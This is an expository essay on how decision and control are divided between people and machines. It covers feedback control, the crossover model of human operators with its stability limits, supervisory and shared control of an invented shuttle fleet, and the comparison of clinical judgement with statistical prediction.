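# How human and machine decision and control differ, and how to share control between them

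## What it means to decide and to control

People and machines share the work of deciding and controlling in aircraft, power stations, hospitals and banks, and increasingly on city streets. A *decision* is a choice among options at a particular moment, such as whether to admit a patient or stop a vehicle. *Control* means continually correcting a process to keep it near a desired state, as when a driver keeps a car in its lane. *Automation* means any machine that senses, decides or acts in place of a person, from a thermostat to a program that books flights. The *operator* is the person who controls, supervises or can take over an automated system.

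Engineers and psychologists have argued for decades about which tasks people should do and which machines should do. A 1951 list of human and machine strengths was an early attempt to settle the question. In *Automation*, the MIT engineer Sheridan calls it silly to treat automation and human intelligence as mutually exclusive, and holds that some combination of the two works better than either alone. Which combination is best for a given task depends a good deal on whether the task is to decide or to control.

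### A thermostat and a loan

The standard classroom example of control is a house with a gas furnace. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* works through a case where it is 50°F outside and the thermostat setting rises from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning. The furnace lights and runs until the room is slightly warmer than 65°F, then shuts off. When the room cools to slightly below 65°F, the furnace lights again, and the cycle repeats all day.

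When someone applies for a loan, the bank gathers information on their income, debts and payment history, and an officer or a computer model approves or refuses the loan.

The thermostat and the bank differ in timing, feedback and reversibility. The thermostat acts repeatedly and no single firing of the furnace matters much, whereas the bank chooses once. The thermostat registers the furnace's effect within minutes. The bank finds out whether a loan was wise after months or years, and it mostly never finds out whether it was right to refuse someone. An overheated room cools down by itself. A bank can reopen a refused application, but by then the applicant may have lost the house.

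Deciding and controlling overlap somewhat. Lighting the furnace is a choice between two options, and a bank that tightens its lending rules when defaults rise is controlling its loan book, though very slowly. Designers can usefully ask how soon an error becomes visible and whether the next action can still correct it.

It can also be unclear where in a process the decision happens. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) cites the SCHUFA case, in which the European Union's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. Under the law, a company may therefore have made a decision even if it only supplied the score to a bank.

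### Once round the feedback loop

A *feedback loop* is the cycle of measuring a process, comparing it with the goal, acting on it and measuring again. In the house, a sensor measures the room's temperature. Subtracting that reading from the wanted temperature gives the error, which the controller turns into a command to open or close the gas valve. The furnace is the actuator, the part that acts on the process. The process is the house, which warms up while losing heat through its walls, a loss engineers call a disturbance. The sensor then takes a new reading and the cycle repeats.

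A control loop corrects only what its sensor measures. If the thermostat is in a living room with a roaring fire, anyone working in the study will be cold. The Pearson chapter also tells a story about a new worker in a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him keeping the reading down by holding the thermometer under the cold tap, and they got out just before the explosion.

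Some controllers do without the measurement. An *open-loop* controller acts without checking the result, while a *closed-loop* controller measures the result and uses it. The same chapter compares the two on a car's cruise control. In the simplified car, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill gradient takes away 5 mph. If *u* is the throttle angle, *w* the gradient in per cent and *y* the speed, then

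*y* = 10*u* − 5*w*.

Suppose the driver wants 65 mph. The open-loop controller sets the throttle at 6.5 degrees and leaves it there. On a flat road, the car goes exactly 65 mph. On a 1% slope, it slows to 60 mph, an error of 7.69%, and the controller does not correct it.

The closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and sets the throttle at ten times the shortfall, so *u* = 10(65 − *y*). Putting this into the first equation gives

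*y* = (6500 − 5*w*) / 101.

The car now does 64.36 mph on the flat and 64.31 mph on the slope, so the hill slows it by about 0.05 mph, or 0.0769%. Feedback has divided the effect of the hill by 101 without using any information about hills. A small drawback is that the car runs 0.64 mph slow even on the flat, because this controller opens the throttle only in response to an error, so some error has to remain.

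The sum also leaves out the time the car takes to reach its new speed. Real processes lag, and a controller that corrects a lagging process too strongly can make the error worse, just as a public-address system squeals when its microphone picks up its own loudspeakers. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook, lists instability as a drawback of feedback, along with sensor errors, which feed straight into the process.

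By this standard, the loan decision is open-loop for the applicant. The bank decides using what is in the file, and nothing that happens afterwards corrects that decision.

### Three kinds of automation

The thermostat and the cruise control are fixed-rule controllers. An engineer wrote the rule, another engineer can read it, and the same input always gives the same output. Safety regulators rely heavily on this predictability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that flight software and reactor protection systems must respond deterministically, because a system that performs well on average is still a problem if nobody can predict what it will do in a particular case.

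A learned model gets its rule from examples. Developers build a credit-scoring model by feeding a program many past loans and their outcomes, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its scores fit those outcomes. Nobody wrote the rule, and often nobody can state it in words. The model may be as repeatable as a thermostat, but its accuracy on a new applicant depends on how closely that applicant resembles the ones in the data. Many products combine learned and fixed rules. A modern thermostat may learn a household's habits to choose the temperature, then hold that temperature by a fixed rule.

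Language-model agents are the newest kind. A language model learns from large amounts of text and produces text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers make one into an agent by adding code, known as scaffolding, that connects it to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans, uses its tools and plans again. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works through several steps whose outcomes are uncertain, has little or no human oversight, and may delegate tasks to other agents.

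*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that an AI agent can cause harm directly. A chatbot often causes harm only when a person acts on its output, for instance by running bad code it wrote.

Agents are also less repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues measured this by running each task several times under identical conditions. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of the runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, since both give the same result every time. Nine successes in ten give 0.64, and five in ten give zero. Using a wider set of twelve measures that also covers robustness, predictability and safety, they found across 15 models and two benchmarks that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Later models may do better, but an engineer can't infer from one successful trial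 what an agent will do next time under the same conditions, as they could with a thermostat's fixed rule.

### Direct, supervisory and shared control

In *direct control* the person closes the feedback loop. A driver watches the road, notices the car drifting and turns the wheel.

In *supervisory control*, a person sets goals and watches while automation handles the moment-to-moment control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, compares it to managing staff, where the supervisor gives general directions and the subordinates work out the details and report back in summary. Its simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

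Supervisory control has a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and actuators, and can respond to new information without instructions from the supervisor. In the broad sense, the computer may only turn raw data into a readable display or a short command into detailed movements, without reacting to the result. Because the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, the two can look identical from the control room until something unexpected gets in the way.

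The supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from what happened. Small adjustments during monitoring take moments. After intervening, the supervisor gives the computer new instructions, but uses lessons from experience to revise the planning only at long intervals. One supervisor can oversee many low-level controllers at once, which is much of the arrangement's appeal, though people find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely needs intervention.

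In *shared control*, a person and a machine act on the same controls at the same time, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system both push on the steering wheel. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this from trading control, in which the machine and the person take turns. Its definition excludes warning lights and decision aids, which help a person perceive but take no part in the action. It also requires that either party could do the task alone under ideal circumstances. Sheridan once used the term differently, for a person who supervises some variables and directly controls others, so it helps to check which sense a specification uses.

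### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

"Human in the loop" is a looser phrase than any of these. Baum and Laux observe that computer scientists use it both for a worker who labels training examples and for a manager who could, in theory, override an automated hiring recommendation.

They resolve this by asking what the person's action causes. A human is *in* the loop, acting as a gate, if the process cannot produce its output without that human's contribution. A human is *on* the loop, acting as a switch, if the process runs by default and the human can step in to stop or change it. A computer that acts only once the operator approves has a gate, while one that gives the operator ten seconds to object and then acts has a switch. If the operator is distracted, the first computer does nothing and the second goes ahead, yet traditional scales of automation place the two arrangements next to each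 other, as though the second were only slightly more automated.

One vehicle can share control with its driver in several ways. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override, so people can influence it only beforehand, through settings such as how readily the brakes trigger. Baum and Laux add that a person in the right position to influence a decision also needs the information, ability and authority to do so.

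Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the phrase "in the loop" for decision systems altogether, because it covers both receiving information and being able to act on it. In a robot, information travels from the sensors to the controller and instructions travel back to the actuators, forming a loop. A person placed in that loop can change what the machine does. In everyday speech, keeping colleagues "in the loop" means keeping them informed, usually with no expectation that they will act.

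They add that most decision systems have no return path. The facts about a loan applicant, for example, come from many places, and the outcome does not routinely flow back to them. Calling such a system "human in the loop" is therefore falsely reassuring, because it implies a control loop that isn't there. A company can use the phrase to make a system sound supervised without saying what the supervisor can do, which they call humanwashing, after greenwashing. They accept that some learning processes are real loops, in which people's corrections improve a model over time, but point out that those loops exist to teach the model, not to oversee it.

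*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), however, defends the control loop as a compact description of AI systems that act with a high degree of independence. The defence is fair for agents. An agent that edits a program, runs it, reads the error message and edits again is in a loop in the full engineering sense, and a person can have a definite place in that loop. The criticism is strongest for one-off judgements such as the loan.

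Even a real gate can give less protection than it seems to. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how a system can shift an operator's attention and confidence, and so shape their judgement, while the operator keeps formal authority. For example, a loan officer who must sign every refusal is a gate, even if they see the model's score before opening the file. But that officer may never stop a refusal, so a buyer should ask for evidence that they sometimes do.

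### The shuttle fleet

This example, with an invented fleet and invented numbers, illustrates the arithmetic of shared control. A city runs 40 automated shuttles that travel at up to 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and 3 remote operators look after them from a control room.

Each shuttle uses fixed-rule controllers to hold its speed and stay in its lane. A learned model detects pedestrians and parked vans in the camera images. A language-model agent in the control room changes the routes when a street closes. Staying in the lane is an example of control, while stopping for a passenger who has fallen is an example of a decision.

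The operators mostly supervise. Each can also drive a shuttle from a desk, but three operators can drive only three shuttles at once, so the other 37 must drive themselves or stand still. If the operators only watch and divide their attention evenly, each shuttle gets 3 × 60 / 40 = 4.5 seconds of a person's attention per minute. At full speed, a shuttle travels 600 metres in that minute, and an operator watches it for 45 of those metres.

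A shuttle needs an operator's approval to cross a solid line and pass a broken-down van, and this approval is a gate because the shuttle waits until it comes. Each operator also has a stop button for every shuttle, which is a switch because the shuttle keeps going unless someone presses it. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a shuttle at top speed, the shuttle would cover that distance in one second, so no operator is usefully in or on the loop. The engineers who chose the braking settings months before decided how the shuttle would respond.

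## How people and machines control a moving process

In the Second World War, gunners aimed power-driven guns by hand. When the target drifted off the sight, they moved a grip to bring the gun back onto it. Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in England, wanted to know whether a gunner's movements followed the aiming error by a simple rule. If twice the error produced roughly twice the correction, engineers could treat the gunner as a component of a feedback loop and apply their existing theory of automatic machinery.

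McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, quote two earlier researchers, Crowley and Skan, who thought it almost impossible to study piloted flight mathematically because a pilot would change technique with each new aircraft, perhaps without noticing. Tustin dealt with this difficulty by splitting a person's action into a part that follows a linear rule fitted to the task and a *remnant* that the rule doesn't explain.

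Crowley and Skan were right that people change technique, but after the war Duane McRuer and other engineers found that the changes follow a pattern. Designers can use that pattern to estimate whether a person, a machine or neither can control a given process, based on how fast the control loop has to correct errors and how late each correction arrives.

### The crossover model

In the experiments behind the pattern, a person watched a screen that showed only the error, such as the distance between a dot and a fixed line, and moved a stick to keep the error at zero. The disturbance looked random, so nobody could learn it. In the runs McRuer and Krendel use as their introduction, a professional instructor pilot held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger while an analogue computer simulated one process after another.

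The processes differed in what the stick did. In a *rate-controlled* process, the stick sets how fast the output changes, roughly as a steering wheel does for a car's heading at moderate speed. In an *acceleration-controlled* process, the stick sets how fast that rate changes, as thrusters do for a spacecraft's rotation when nothing damps it. An *unstable* process runs away from zero by itself, like a broomstick balanced on a palm.

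On the rate-controlled process, the pilot's stick movements looked like a copy of the error, scaled up and delayed by 0.14 seconds. Copying the error doesn't work for an acceleration-controlled process, because the output is still moving fast when the error reaches zero, so it overshoots. The pilot instead responded to how quickly the error was changing, and eased off before the dot reached the line. When the stick moved the output directly, an untrained non-pilot built up the stick movement gradually, like a running total of the error.

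Each time, the operator made up for what the process lacked, and the two together behaved in much the same way. The *crossover model* puts this in one line:

operator × process = (ωc / jω) e^(−jωτ)

The symbol ω is the frequency at which the error swings back and forth, in radians per second. A full swing is 6.28 radians, so 3 radians per second means one swing about every two seconds. The symbol j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing. Dividing by jω makes the response weaker as the swings get faster, and makes it lag the error by a quarter of a swing, or 90 degrees.

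ωc is the *crossover frequency*, at which the response is exactly as large as the error. The loop corrects slower swings well and has little effect on faster ones, so ωc is in practice the highest rate of change it can deal with. τ is the *effective time delay*, the lag in seconds between an error appearing and the correction taking hold. In a person it lumps together seeing, deciding and the slowness of muscle. The term e^(−jωτ) shifts the response later by τ without changing its size.

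The equation fixes only the product, so an engineer who knows the process can divide the process out and predict what the operator will do. The prediction holds near the crossover frequency and gets worse far above or below it. This is usually good enough, because behaviour near crossover largely determines whether the loop is stable. The prediction also assumes a trained person who is paying full attention, and McRuer and Krendel describe their data as the best performance a designer can expect from pilots.

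The remnant, the part of the operator's movements left unexplained, limits how small the error can get. Measurements show that it is spread smoothly across frequencies, whereas it would cluster at particular frequencies if people sampled the screen at regular intervals, as a digital controller does. McRuer and Krendel conclude that something in the person varies randomly from moment to moment. They attribute this variation to the person's delay, but admit that choosing the delay over the strength of response is somewhat arbitrary. The remnant grows with the error and is larger when the operator has to respond to rates of change. A little of it remains even when nothing is disturbing the loop. Designers usually model it as noise added to what the operator sees.

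### How much delay a loop can bear

The example pilot's delay depended heavily on the process. It was 0.07 seconds for a mildly unstable process, 0.14 seconds for the rate-controlled process, and 0.43 seconds for the acceleration-controlled one, where the pilot had to judge how fast the error was changing.

McRuer and Krendel got these figures by sliding one pen trace along another until the two matched by eye. They also report fits to more careful measurements, which give 0.18, 0.33 and 0.13 seconds for the same kinds of process. The order is the same but the range is narrower, so the order is more reliable than the exact figures. Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II* give 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as typical.

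The stability limit follows directly from the model. At the crossover frequency the response is as large as the error. The division by jω has already put it 90 degrees behind, and the delay adds another ωcτ radians. If the total reaches 180 degrees, the correction arrives half a swing late, when the error has already changed sign, and pushes the error further out. The loop then keeps its own oscillation going. It is stable only while the delay contributes less than the remaining 90 degrees, which is π/2 radians:

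ωcτ < π/2

The *phase margin* is how much more lag the loop can have before it oscillates out of control. In degrees, it is 90 − 57.3ωcτ.

The table applies this to the example pilot and to a machine with an illustrative delay of 0.02 seconds. The values in the last column leave a margin of 45 degrees, a common engineering target.

| Controller and process | Delay τ (s) | Stability limit on ωc (rad/s) | ωc with a 45-degree margin (rad/s) |
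|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, rate-controlled | 0.14 | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| Pilot, acceleration-controlled | 0.43 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Machine | 0.02 | 79 | 39 |

People work closer to the stability limit than most engineers would allow a machine to. In the fitted data, pilots controlled the rate process at a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second with a delay of 0.18 seconds, which by the formula leaves a phase margin of 41 degrees. On the acceleration process, their crossover frequency was 3.25 radians per second and their delay was 0.33 seconds, which leaves 29 degrees.

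A designer also needs to know how fast the loop has to be. McRuer and Krendel derive a rule of thumb for a target whose movements are spread evenly over all frequencies up to some maximum ωi:

(typical error / typical target movement)² = ⅓ (ωi / ωc)²

"Typical" here means root-mean-square. The rule leaves out the remnant and works when ωi is well below ωc. If the target moves at up to 1 radian per second and the error must stay within 10% of its movement, the rule gives a required crossover of 5.8 radians per second. A skilled pilot could just about manage that on a rate-controlled process, with a margin of 44 degrees. On an acceleration-controlled process, 5.8 is beyond the pilot's limit of 3.7, so a machine has to do the job. A target that moves at up to 15 radians per second would need a crossover of 87, which is too fast for the machine as well. The designer would then have to shorten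 the machine's delay, accept a larger error or change the process.

When a target moves so fast that its movements approach the crossover frequency, an operator who corrects more strongly makes the error bigger. McRuer and Krendel report that people sensibly correct less then.

### Processes that run away

The limit is stricter for an unstable process, because the error grows before the correction takes effect. An uncorrected error grows as e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate, and doubles every 0.69/λ seconds. The simplest remedy is proportional control, which applies a correction proportional to the error.

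For a process of this kind, the lag at frequency ω is 180 degrees minus the angle whose tangent is ω/λ. Delay takes away a further ωτ, which leaves a phase margin, in radians, of

arctan(ω/λ) − ωτ

The arctangent of a positive number is smaller than the number, so the margin is less than ω/λ − ωτ, which equals (ω/λ)(1 − λτ). If λτ is 1 or more, the margin is negative at every frequency, and no strength of response will hold the process. If λτ is below 1, the margin is positive at low enough frequencies, and some strength of response will hold it. At λτ = 1, an error grows to about 2.7 times its original size before the correction takes effect.

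A controller with a delay of 0.14 seconds can handle an error growth rate of up to 7.1 per second, at which an error doubles in about a tenth of a second. The machine, with a delay of 0.02 seconds, could handle a rate of up to 50 per second. The pilot had little trouble with the mildly unstable process, which had a growth rate of 2 per second. Responding to the error's rate of change as well as its size raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

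Researchers use this limit to test people. In the "critical task" that McRuer and Krendel describe, the computer gradually raises λ until the person loses control. The score is the value of λ at that moment, and 1/λ measures the person's delay. A score of 5.5, for example, means a delay of 0.18 seconds. Laboratories have used the task to study alcohol, fatigue, heat and enforced bed rest, since anything that lengthens the delay lowers the score.

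### Steering a shuttle through a video link

Suppose an operator in the invented shuttle fleet drives a shuttle from the control-room desk and corrects its heading with a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second. Heading is roughly rate-controlled, so 0.14 seconds is a reasonable but optimistic estimate of the delay. The delay adds 3 × 0.14 = 0.42 radians, or 24 degrees, of phase lag, which leaves a phase margin of 66 degrees.

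Suppose the video link adds 0.3 seconds. The total delay is then 0.44 seconds, which uses up 76 degrees and leaves a margin of 14. The shuttle would weave down the street, and another 0.1 seconds of delay would make the steering unstable. With the fitted delay of 0.18 seconds instead of 0.14, the margin over the link is only about 7 degrees.

To get the 66 degrees back, the operator has to correct more slowly, at 0.42 / 0.44, or about 0.95 radians per second. The typical error is then about three times as large, because the rule of thumb makes it inversely proportional to ωc. The shuttle can make up for this by slowing to about a third of its speed, since the same bend then requires steering changes at a third of the rate. A shuttle that the operator could steer at 10 metres per second without the link should travel at about 3.2 metres per second (11 km/h) with it.

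Even 3 radians per second may be too fast if the picture is poor. McRuer and Krendel class a driver's task as acceleration-controlled when the only cues are nearby lane markings with little view ahead. The pilot's delay for that kind of process was 0.43 seconds. Adding the link's delay brings the total to 0.73 seconds, which puts the limit at 2.2 radians per second, so an operator who tried to correct at 3 would lose control. A wider camera view could therefore improve stability as much as a faster link.

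A desk may also lack sensations that help a driver on board. *Manual Control Cybernetics* (Mulder, Pool and colleagues, 2017) explains that a gust or a rough road pushes on the steering wheel through the tyres, and that a driver's arms resist by reflex before the car has moved enough for the driver to see it. The same reflexes act when a machine also pushes on the wheel. The paper also describes an experiment in which seven pilots flew a rolling task in an aircraft and in a simulator. When the simulator's motion was weaker than the aircraft's, the pilots responded less strongly to the error and relied more on judging its rate of change by eye, which takes more effort.

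Dividing the work differently avoids most of the problem. If an onboard controller holds the lane with a 0.02-second delay, the operator can send a path instead of steering movements, and the video delay then affects only the choice of path.

### How machine controllers work

The commonest machine controller is the *proportional-integral-derivative*, or PID, controller. The simple cruise control described earlier used only the first of these terms, and so always ran slightly slow. A PID controller adds the other two:

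command = *a* × error + *b* × accumulated error + *c* × rate of change of error

The accumulated error, or integral, keeps growing until the car reaches exactly 65 mph. The throttle settles at 6.5 degrees on the flat and 7 degrees on a 1% slope, with zero error in both cases. The rate term, or derivative, reduces the command as the error shrinks.

People do something close to this. McRuer and Krendel's fuller model of a pilot also has separate channels for the accumulated error, the error and its rate of change, and adds one for the error's acceleration, but they found very little evidence that anyone uses more than two channels at once. Using the rate of change lengthens a person's delay, while in a machine it amplifies any jitter in the sensor.

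A PID controller acts on its sensor's readings whether or not they are true, and false readings have contributed to accidents. The basic formula also has no limit on the command. Suppose the car's throttle opens no further than 9 degrees, which limits the car to 60 mph on a 6% hill. The accumulated error keeps growing during the climb, and at the crest the car surges past 65 mph while that error shrinks. Engineers prevent this by stopping the accumulation when the actuator reaches its limit. The formula contains no model of the process either, but an engineer chose *a*, *b* and *c* for a particular car, and those values may be wrong when it tows a heavy trailer.

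*Model-predictive control* uses a model of the process to predict, at each step, what would happen over the next few seconds under many possible sequences of commands. The controller picks the sequence that best balances low error against low effort, carries out only the first command, and then starts again with fresh measurements. Before choosing, it can rule out any sequence that would exceed the actuators' limits.

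However, predictive control has more requirements. The model has to be accurate, the sensors have to give a good estimate of the process's present state, and the computer has to finish before the next command is due. The prediction also has to reach far enough ahead. For example, a shuttle that travels at 10 metres per second and should brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If its controller predicts only 2 seconds ahead, the prediction covers 20 metres, and by the time a parked van comes within that distance, the shuttle has to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. A prediction of 5 seconds would be enough.

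A *learned policy* is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings directly into commands. Developers train it by having it imitate recorded human driving or rewarding good results over many trials, usually in simulation. They don't have to write down a model of the process or a list of actuator limits, because the training reflects both. But the policy learns only the process behavior and limits present in training, so one that learned to steer in a simulator with a lag of 0.02 seconds may weave on a vehicle whose steering motor takes 0.1 seconds.

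An engineer can calculate the phase margin of a PID loop on paper but has to measure the margin of a learned policy. One way is to add delay until the vehicle begins to oscillate. The added delay multiplied by the crossover frequency gives the margin in radians. For example, a loop with a crossover of 3 radians per second that begins to oscillate with 0.3 seconds of added delay has a margin of 0.9 radians, or 52 degrees. The same test works on a human operator in a simulator.

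The limit also applies to intelligent controllers. If the language-model agent in the shuttle control room takes 2 seconds to respond, it could hold a crossover frequency of at most 0.8 radians per second, and a safe one would be about half that. At that speed, the agent can close a street on the route map but shouldn't steer a shuttle.

### What people add

In most real tasks, people can see what is coming as well as react to errors, and this preview can cancel a delay. A driver who sees a bend a second ahead can start turning early enough for the car to turn on time.

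Mulder and colleagues describe experiments that measured how people use preview by comparing tracking with no view of the path ahead and tracking with a one-second view. The results are consistent with people attending to two points on the path. The far point, typically 0.6 to 2 seconds ahead, guides slow, broad movements. The near point, typically 0.1 to 0.9 seconds ahead, guides quick extra movements made without checking the result. For a shuttle at full speed, the far point would be 6 to 20 metres ahead.

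By the time the video picture appears, the shuttle is already 3 metres beyond the position it shows. On a clear street, the operator can compensate by looking 3 metres further ahead, so the weaving that the calculation predicts need not happen on an ordinary bend. But a gust of wind or a patch of ice gives no preview, so the operator can only react, with the full 0.44-second delay.

People also learn movements and then make them without feedback. Some evidence is that people track targets that move in a repeating pattern better than irregular targets of similar speed, and can keep following the pattern for a while with reasonable accuracy after experimenters switch off the display. Mulder and colleagues report that when the pattern is regular, the part of a person's response that anticipates the target has a delay close to zero, which is too short for a reaction.

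To control a process well without feedback, a person must predict how it will respond and work backwards from the movement they want to the command that produces it. In one experiment, twelve people tracked a target that moved in straight ramps. Their commands were close to this ideal for slow movements but departed from it above about 2 radians per second, and they used feedback to correct the remaining error. Mulder and colleagues describe 24 beginners who trained for 100 runs in one simulator setting before changing to another, and report that this skill develops very slowly.

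Third, people can adapt when the process changes, for example because a part fails. Sometimes they must do so urgently. Suppose an operator has been responding in proportion to the error on a rate-controlled process, and the process becomes acceleration-controlled. It now lags by 180 degrees even before any human delay, which leaves no phase margin. The loop is unstable until the operator begins responding to how fast the error is changing.

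Mulder and colleagues report early results from an experiment that made almost exactly this change 40 seconds into each run. The operator adapted in the right way, responding less to the error and more to its rate of change. But the adjustment came later than the ideal and differed from run to run, and the operator's behaviour also drifted when nothing had changed. These results come from only three runs, so they show that people can adapt, but not how quickly a designer can expect them to.

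Machines can do versions of all three. A model-predictive controller uses preview if it has a map of the road, and engineers can build controllers that store movements or adjust themselves to a changed process. But the engineers have to foresee the need and supply the map or specify the range of changes. A person may cope with a change that nobody planned for, if they notice it in time.

### An exceptional task

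These abilities are the basis of Mulder and colleagues' main objection to the crossover model, which is that researchers can so far model "only the exception in manual control, and not the rule". The exception is the bare laboratory task, in which a trained person sees only the present error, cannot predict it and controls a process that never changes. A year earlier, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Fundamental Issues in Manual Control Cybernetics* that it is hard to think of an everyday control task without preview. They added that the theory easily fails even in the laboratory, because if the target follows one slow, regular wave, people soon learn the wave and stop merely reacting.

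Researchers designed the experiments to discourage such learning. They held conditions constant, trained participants thoroughly and averaged over whole runs, which gave clean data but hid any change in a person during a run.

Kleinman and Baron (1971) made an early attempt to go beyond the crossover model in *Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory*. They assumed that a trained and motivated operator does as well as human limits allow. Their model represents those limits as delay and noise, then calculates the best possible control within them. It can handle several displays and controls at once, a case in which the crossover approach relies heavily on the engineer's intuition. They report remarkable agreement with measurements, but Mulder and colleagues object that models of this type have too many adjustable parameters for an experiment to confirm.

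The two-point model of preview is more modest and easier to check, since researchers built it from measured responses and each of its parameters has a physical meaning. With no preview, it can reduce to the older model of a person reacting to the error, so the earlier results still hold in that case. Mulder and colleagues say it isn't yet a general theory. They still lack rules for how its parameters change with the process and the path, and research on real driving, with a moving view and a moving body, was only starting when they wrote.

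Tohidi and Yildiz (2020), in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, modelled how a pilot adapts. Their simulated pilot starts without information about the process and keeps adjusting its responses until pilot and process together match the crossover model. They prove that the adjustment succeeds as long as the delay stays below some limit. Engineers could use this simulated pilot to test an aircraft whose behaviour changes in flight. The model still uses the crossover pattern as its target and assumes that the person's delay is known and constant, whereas the example pilot's delay ranged from 0.07 to 0.43 seconds depending on the process.

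The objection applies mainly to the crossover model as a description of ordinary driving, where it leaves out most of what a driver does and underrates a person who can see the road. The model is still a good guide to how people handle a gust, a skid or a sudden failure, because nobody can see these coming and the person can only react to the error. The designer of a remotely steered vehicle should therefore set its top speed by the disturbances the operator can't foresee, using the longest delay the link produces in service rather than the average.

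## How people and machines decide cases

One diagnosis or bail decision shows very little about whether a person or a machine decides better, so researchers have to collect many cases with known outcomes and compare the two on all of them. In a tracking experiment, by contrast, a single run contains many corrections to measure.

### A fair comparison

Psychologists have argued about this comparison since the 1950s. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two methods of combining the facts of a case. In the *clinical* method, a person considers them informally, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the *mechanical* method, an equation or another fixed procedure produces the answer. Judges and loan officers use the clinical method in this sense, just as doctors do.

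People and the model should judge the same cases without knowing the outcomes, and the developers must not have used those cases to build the model. The tester also has to choose beforehand which outcome both will predict. According to *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), judges in New York City decide on release by predicting whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. A model that predicts new arrests, however accurate, predicts a different outcome.

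To compare how well people or machines make yes-or-no decisions, a tester has to hold one kind of mistake constant. A judge who jails more people before trial will see fewer crimes by those released, even if the judge is no better at predicting who would commit one. Testers usually compare crime at the same jailing rate, or jailing rates at the same level of crime.

The result also depends on what each side saw. If a doctor examined the patient and the model read only the notes, the doctor may do better because of better information rather than better judgement. Written vignettes, or short case descriptions, give both sides the same facts, but the writer has already picked out the facts that matter. With a real patient, that is a large part of the work, so a high score on vignettes is weak evidence of how well a doctor or model would do in a clinic.

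Even a tool that predicts better than people may not improve their decisions. In *Man and machine*, a review of research on criminal courts, Dyevre (2026) treats whether tools predict better and whether they improve decisions as separate questions, and finds that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### How experts recognise a case

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting companies make good decisions when they have no time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, and that was enough. The researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two.

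*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how the commanders made decisions, a process researchers call *recognition-primed decision making*. The fire resembles a pattern the commander knows, and the pattern brings a plausible action to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out in this building and gives the order if it would work. If the action has a flaw, the commander changes it, and moves on to the next most plausible action only if no change will fix it.

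The commander can decide quickly because of a store of patterns learned over more than ten years of real and imagined fires. Chess masters rely on a similar store, which researchers have estimated at 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

Experts often can't say what they recognised. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers asked them about particular incidents and listed the signs they had noticed. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. After nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, the researchers turned them into a training programme.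 Developers can use the same kind of interview to find inputs for a model.

### How a rule weighs a case

A statistical rule multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Here is an invented rule for the chance that a defendant misses a court date:

score = −2 + 0.8 × (earlier missed dates) − 0.5 × (1 if employed, 0 if not)

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

An employed defendant with two earlier missed dates scores −0.9, which gives a 29% chance. Without the job, the score is −0.4 and the chance is 40%. Analysts fit the weights to past cases. The court then chooses a threshold, such as 35%, above which the rule recommends detention.

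Larger learned models also let one fact change the weight of another, so a missed date last month can count for more than one ten years ago. A language model instead reads the file as text and writes an answer. Unless its developers trained it on outcomes from similar cases, nobody has fitted its weighting of the facts to the task.

Kahneman and Klein list demanding conditions for building a rule. The developers need confidence that they have the right variables, an outcome they can measure reliably and a body of similar cases. The benefit has to justify the cost, and circumstances must be unlikely to change enough to make the rule outdated. A shuttle control room that deals with blocked streets every day could meet these conditions for predicting delays, but not for a vehicle fire that happens once in five years.

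### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein were surprised to agree on when to trust expert intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which he found it faulty, while Klein had spent much of his on ways to use it.

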